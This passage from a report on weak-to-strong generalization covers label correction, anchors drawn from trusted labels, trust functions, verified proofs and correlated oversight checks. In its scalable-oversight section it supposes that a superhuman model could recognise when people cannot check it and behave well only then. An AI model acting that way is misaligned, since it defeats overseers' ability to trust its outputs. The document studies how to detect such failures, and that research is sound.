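The method corrects weak labels by weighing them against the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply B and is right 60% of the time on similar examples. If the strong model puts the chance that A is better at 80%, Bayes' rule gives

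(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73,

so the corrected label favors A. If the strong model puts that chance at only 55%, the result is about 0.45 and the supervisor's label stands. In the production trial, the model's preferences between replies were too slight to correct many labels usefully. The team suspects that it drew out those preferences badly, because it only asked the model for a one-token choice between A and B. It also suggests a more general reason, which is that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets on which they were found.

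A follow-up shows that a stricter procedure can produce better transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. A further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

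The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehavior. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods. They kept a different test for the final check, made up of conversations in which another AI model invents new situations to provoke the misbehavior. The chosen methods helped in almost every case, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the result did not generalize.

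This is the best evidence that a method chosen on varied tasks can work on new ones. But the study used no weak supervisors, and all of its tests had usable scores. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research tasks that are hard to supervise. Canavan and colleagues, whose stress tests included easy-to-hard methods, also warn that standard benchmarks can make a method look better than it would be in practice.

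### Predicting what the supervisor would say

The main objection to this view is that a student may learn the wrong thing without any effect on its test scores. A model trained on human labels could learn to give the correct answer or to predict the answer a person would give, and these are the same whenever people label the question correctly.

Suppose people answer all 1,000 questions in a test correctly. A student that has learned to answer correctly and a student that has learned to imitate people will both score 100%. On 1,000 harder questions, of which people get 700 right, the first would still score 100% and the second only 70%. Adding more questions of the original kind would not show which student is which.

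Weak-to-strong experiments partly avoid this problem because the supervisor is a small model whose mistakes researchers can identify. Their results carry over to human supervision only if human mistakes affect the student in a similar way. Burns and colleagues examined this by changing the mistakes while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. They flipped some of the correct labels, either at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on examples where the strong ceiling model was especially unsure or confident.

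Generalization varied widely between these sets of labels, though all were equally accurate. Students learned easily recognizable mistakes, such as those on the longest prompts, much faster than the small model's mistakes. With random mistakes, they often kept improving throughout training, since there was no pattern to copy. A method's record with supervisors of 70% accuracy therefore doesn't show how it will do with a different supervisor of the same accuracy.

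In the most extreme version, the team made the weak supervisor trivial to imitate by adding its answer to every prompt. On the same language tasks, this change cut average PGR from about 0.2 to 0.002 with naive finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, the gain with the confidence loss drops from 16 points to about one.

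Real supervision will rarely be this easy to imitate. If larger students kept copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, imitation would become less of a problem as models improved.

Burns and colleagues do not rely on that trend. Their student models had no particular reason to be good at predicting a small language model's mistakes, but future models, trained on enormous amounts of human writing, will have had far more practice at predicting people. The experiments may therefore make generalization look easier than it will be with human supervisors.

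One suggested check would come closer to the real problem by having third-graders supervise today's strongest models. The supervisors' mistakes would be human ones, and adults could grade the results. The adults could then detect whether a model imitates the children, but not whether it imitates the adults themselves, because they would mark its answers correct when it repeated their own mistakes.

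## The view that some trusted labels and other evidence are needed

A third view is that label-free measurements and a good record on other tasks help, but someone must also check at least a few answers on the task itself. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that for a simple kind of student, even unlimited unlabeled data can be too little to determine whether the student is more accurate than its supervisor. They also calculate how many correct labels are needed to determine this.

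### Two worlds that look the same

In their example, each input consists of three fair coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisor labels every input 2u + z + v. The student's closest fit is 2u + z, which leaves out only the v term, so the misfit is the average of v², which is 1.

Suppose the correct answer is u/2 + v in world A and exactly the opposite in world B.

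| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | u/2 + v | −u/2 − v |
| Supervisor's label | 2u + z + v | 2u + z + v |
| Student's prediction | 2u + z | 2u + z |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain over supervisor | −1 | +3 |

In world A, for example, the supervisor's error is 1.5u + z. Because the flips are independent, its average squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The student's error is 1.5u + z − v, and the extra term raises the average squared error by 1, to 4.25.

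A second supervisor, with labels −2u + z − v, has the opposite pattern of gains. The inputs, both supervisors' labels and both students are identical in the two worlds. Any rule that uses only these must therefore give the same result in both worlds, although each student beats its supervisor in only one.

For a student that takes the closest fit available to it, Li and Cai show that

gain = misfit − 2 · average(y · r).

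Here y is the correct answer and r is the part of the weak label that the student did not fit. In the example r is v, and the average of y · r is 1 in world A and −1 in world B. If the student can represent the correct answers, this average is zero and the gain equals the misfit, as in the bound that Charikar and colleagues proved.

Even then, a researcher may not know which supervisor to use. Whether the correct answer is u/2 or −u/2, both students have a misfit of 1 and a gain of 1. But the first student's error is 3.25 in one case and 7.25 in the other, and the second student's errors are the reverse.

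The theory covers squared error and linear learners, such as a final layer trained on a fixed representation. It does not cover finetuning a whole language model, so it does not prove that label-free validation must fail there. The example is also artificial, since both supervisors do worse than always answering zero, which has an error of 1.25. Someone who knew roughly how accurate a supervisor is could tell the two worlds apart.

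But for any model, if two possible sets of correct answers fit everything a researcher has observed, no further calculation on those observations can show which set is right. The researcher needs some other reason to rule one out, such as an argument that pretraining makes the true concept salient.

### How many trusted labels are needed

The missing quantity is an average, so researchers can estimate it from a sample. They get correct answers for a few random inputs, multiply each by r and take the mean. Li and Cai call these answers anchors. In the example, one error-free anchor is enough, because y · r is always positive in world A and always negative in world B. With noisy anchors, the number needed rises with the variance of the noise, and it is about four times as large when the gain is half as far from zero.

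Choosing between supervisors requires only the information that distinguishes the candidate students. Three supervisors produce three students, with at most two independent differences between them. These differences are the unresolved directions, except for any that other knowledge already settles. The student's representation may have thousands of other dimensions, but those don't affect the choice because the candidates don't differ along them.

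The expected extra error from choosing an imperfect mix of supervisors is at most b · k ÷ n, where k is the number of unresolved directions, n is the number of anchors and b is an upper limit on the average squared label. With b = 1, k = 2 and n = 200, this bound is 0.01. Knowing the exact equations for how the supervisors were trained could lower k, but nobody has such equations for human supervisors or large language models.

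The anchors' errors must average out to zero, which won't happen if the experts share a bias. The anchors must also include the cases that matter. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none.

Anchors are also useful for finetuned classifiers, where the linear theory doesn't apply. On a two-class task, experts can use them to estimate how often the student is right when it disagrees with the supervisor, which they can't work out from the agreement rate alone. Suppose the two models disagree on 20% of questions, and experts who check 100 of these at random find the student right on 70. The student's estimated accuracy gain over the supervisor is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 12. The experts can estimate this gain without measuring the supervisor's accuracy. But because they don't check the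 questions on which the models agree, they can't tell how often both are wrong, or how accurate the student is overall.

AI judges can only partly replace ground-truth labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's biases can at most halve the number of ground-truth labels needed.

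### Methods that learn which labels to trust

Some recent weak-to-strong methods already use correct labels, but from other datasets. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether the supervisor's answer is correct, using the supervisor's activations. The network learns from labeled data, then scores the weak labels on the target task. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

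For multiple-choice questions, the network learned from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and scored weak labels on five other benchmarks. A 13-billion-parameter student was 73.8% accurate before training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised its accuracy to 74.7%, compared with 80.9% for filtered labels and 81.2% for correct ones. Of eight students, one did significantly better with filtered labels than with correct ones, two did significantly worse, and five showed no significant difference. In competition math, filtered labels produced 89–92% of the improvement that correct labels did, even when the supervisor solved fewer than 5% of the test problems.

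In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a classifier on ARC, a labeled set of science questions, to predict whether the student model can answer a question correctly. When the classifier assigns a high probability that it can, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, the student trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

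The table gives results for a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student. The last two columns show how well the classifier separates questions the student can answer from those it can't (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

| Target task | PGR, selective method | PGR, best of six alternatives | AUROC, trained on target task | AUROC, trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
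| BoolQ (reading) | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K (math) | Not reported | Not reported | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The classifier transferred well from one set of science questions to another, but on math it was slightly worse than chance. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that their network became less reliable when the answer format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess. All their good results used labeled data in the same format as the target task, and for chess the labeled data also came from the same collection of puzzles.

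A student can end up less accurate than its supervisor when the supervisor labels a different kind of data from the kind it learned on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found this with 11 of 19 types of image corruption. Using labeled data from elsewhere therefore assumes, as relying on a method's record does, that the new task is similar enough.

A few anchors from the target task can test that assumption. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a way to set the trust threshold with a small labeled sample from the target. They accept the lowest threshold at which an upper bound on the share of wrong labels stays within a limit, here 10%. The bound is

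observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n),

where n is the number of checked labels above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With δ = 0.05 and an observed error rate of 5%, checking 200 labels gives a bound of 13.7%, which is too high. Checking 1,000 gives 8.9%. In their trial, the rule kept 16.1% of the weak labels, and the true error rate stayed below 10%. The bound strictly holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds calls for a correction.

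### Where trusted answers could come from

For tasks beyond ordinary human judgment, the most direct source of trusted labels is expensive expert review. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studies how to divide a budget between a few high-quality labels and many weak ones, for problems where one good label costs orders of magnitude more than a dollar. But more money doesn't help if the experts can't work out the answer or all make the same mistake.

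Even standard answer keys can be wrong. In the chess experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the weak labels that the dataset marked as wrong with the official best moves. All four students then did slightly worse, and a chess engine often rated the supervisor's "wrong" moves as stronger than the official ones.

For other questions, the correct answer becomes known later. Researchers can score a forecast once the event has happened, even if nobody could have judged the reasoning beforehand. This suits questions where the outcome is clear and mistakes are tolerable.

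Machine-checked proofs can provide trusted labels even for results that people do not yet understand. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

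The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. Rubinstein's readable 265-page guide to the proof still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

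A superhuman result can therefore be checked, but experts had to confirm that the formal statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has an equally exact statement of "this code does what the user wanted" or "this plan is safe" to check.

Burns and colleagues list judgments they would like to elicit from superhuman models, including whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true and whether code contains a backdoor. Some cases can be checked; a working exploit, for example, proves that code is insecure. But none of the three sources can directly show whether a model is reporting what it believes. They also offer little help in judging whether a plan for aligning a much more capable successor will work, since the outcome may be known too late to be useful.

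### Adding other kinds of evidence

When trusted labels are scarce, researchers can improve the human judgments they have. Scalable oversight methods help people evaluate AI outputs, for example by having a model criticize an answer, having two models debate it or splitting a task into easier parts. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post by Jan Leike, one of the paper's co-authors, suggests using these methods to collect better labels and then training a strong model to generalize from them. It also suggests training a model with one method and evaluating it with the other.

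Assisted reviewers could catch mistakes they would recognize once someone pointed them out, such as a false step in a long argument. They would miss mistakes that the assistant also overlooks or that remain hard to judge even after a good explanation.

Leike is wary of taking a "leap of faith" by relying on generalization where no check is possible. A superhuman model would probably know when people can't check its answers, so it could behave well only when they can. Anchors have the same problem if experts can check only certain kinds of question and the model can recognize them, because its accuracy on those questions may be poor evidence of its accuracy on the rest.

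Burns and colleagues adopt a plan with a separate validation step after training, and its main examples of validation are red-teaming and interpretability. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. It could reveal that a student gives dangerous advice when a request is worded unusually, and one clear example is enough to prove the fault. It would miss failures that the testers can't trigger or don't recognize.

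Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, might find that a student's answers depend on a representation of what its supervisor would say, even on questions where imitating the supervisor and answering truthfully would produce the same answer. But they would miss any process that their tools cannot detect or that they misread. Their tools also need validation, as the unsupervised probes did.

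### Checks that fail together

Leike argues that a model that passes many different consistency checks is either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and that each added check makes lying harder. An added check helps less if it has the same weaknesses as the others. Burns and colleagues warn that alignment plans that look different often rely on heavily correlated assumptions.

Suppose a student is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good one passes a given check 95% of the time and a bad one 50%. Passing one check multiplies the odds that the student is good by 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, which raises confidence from 50% to 66%. Passing a second, independent check raises it to 78%, and passing five raises it to 96%. But if the checks always pass or fail together, confidence stays at 66% however many the student passes. Failing a single check lowers confidence from 50% to 9%.

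AI models do tend to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The correction is needed because two models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. On two benchmarks, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

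Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favor models similar to themselves, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. In one case, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Kohli measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

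k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a language-inference task, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the difference.

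Later results on other tasks are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

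These studies compare models' answers, so they don't show that red-teaming, interpretability and assisted review would fail together. A tool that reads activations may have quite different weaknesses from a panel of raters. The methods are more likely to fail together if similar models write the critiques, invent the red-team prompts and interpret the activations, because a shared blind spot could affect all three. A proof checker or an observed outcome doesn't depend on those models' judgment, so even a few such checks are valuable alongside many AI-assisted ones.
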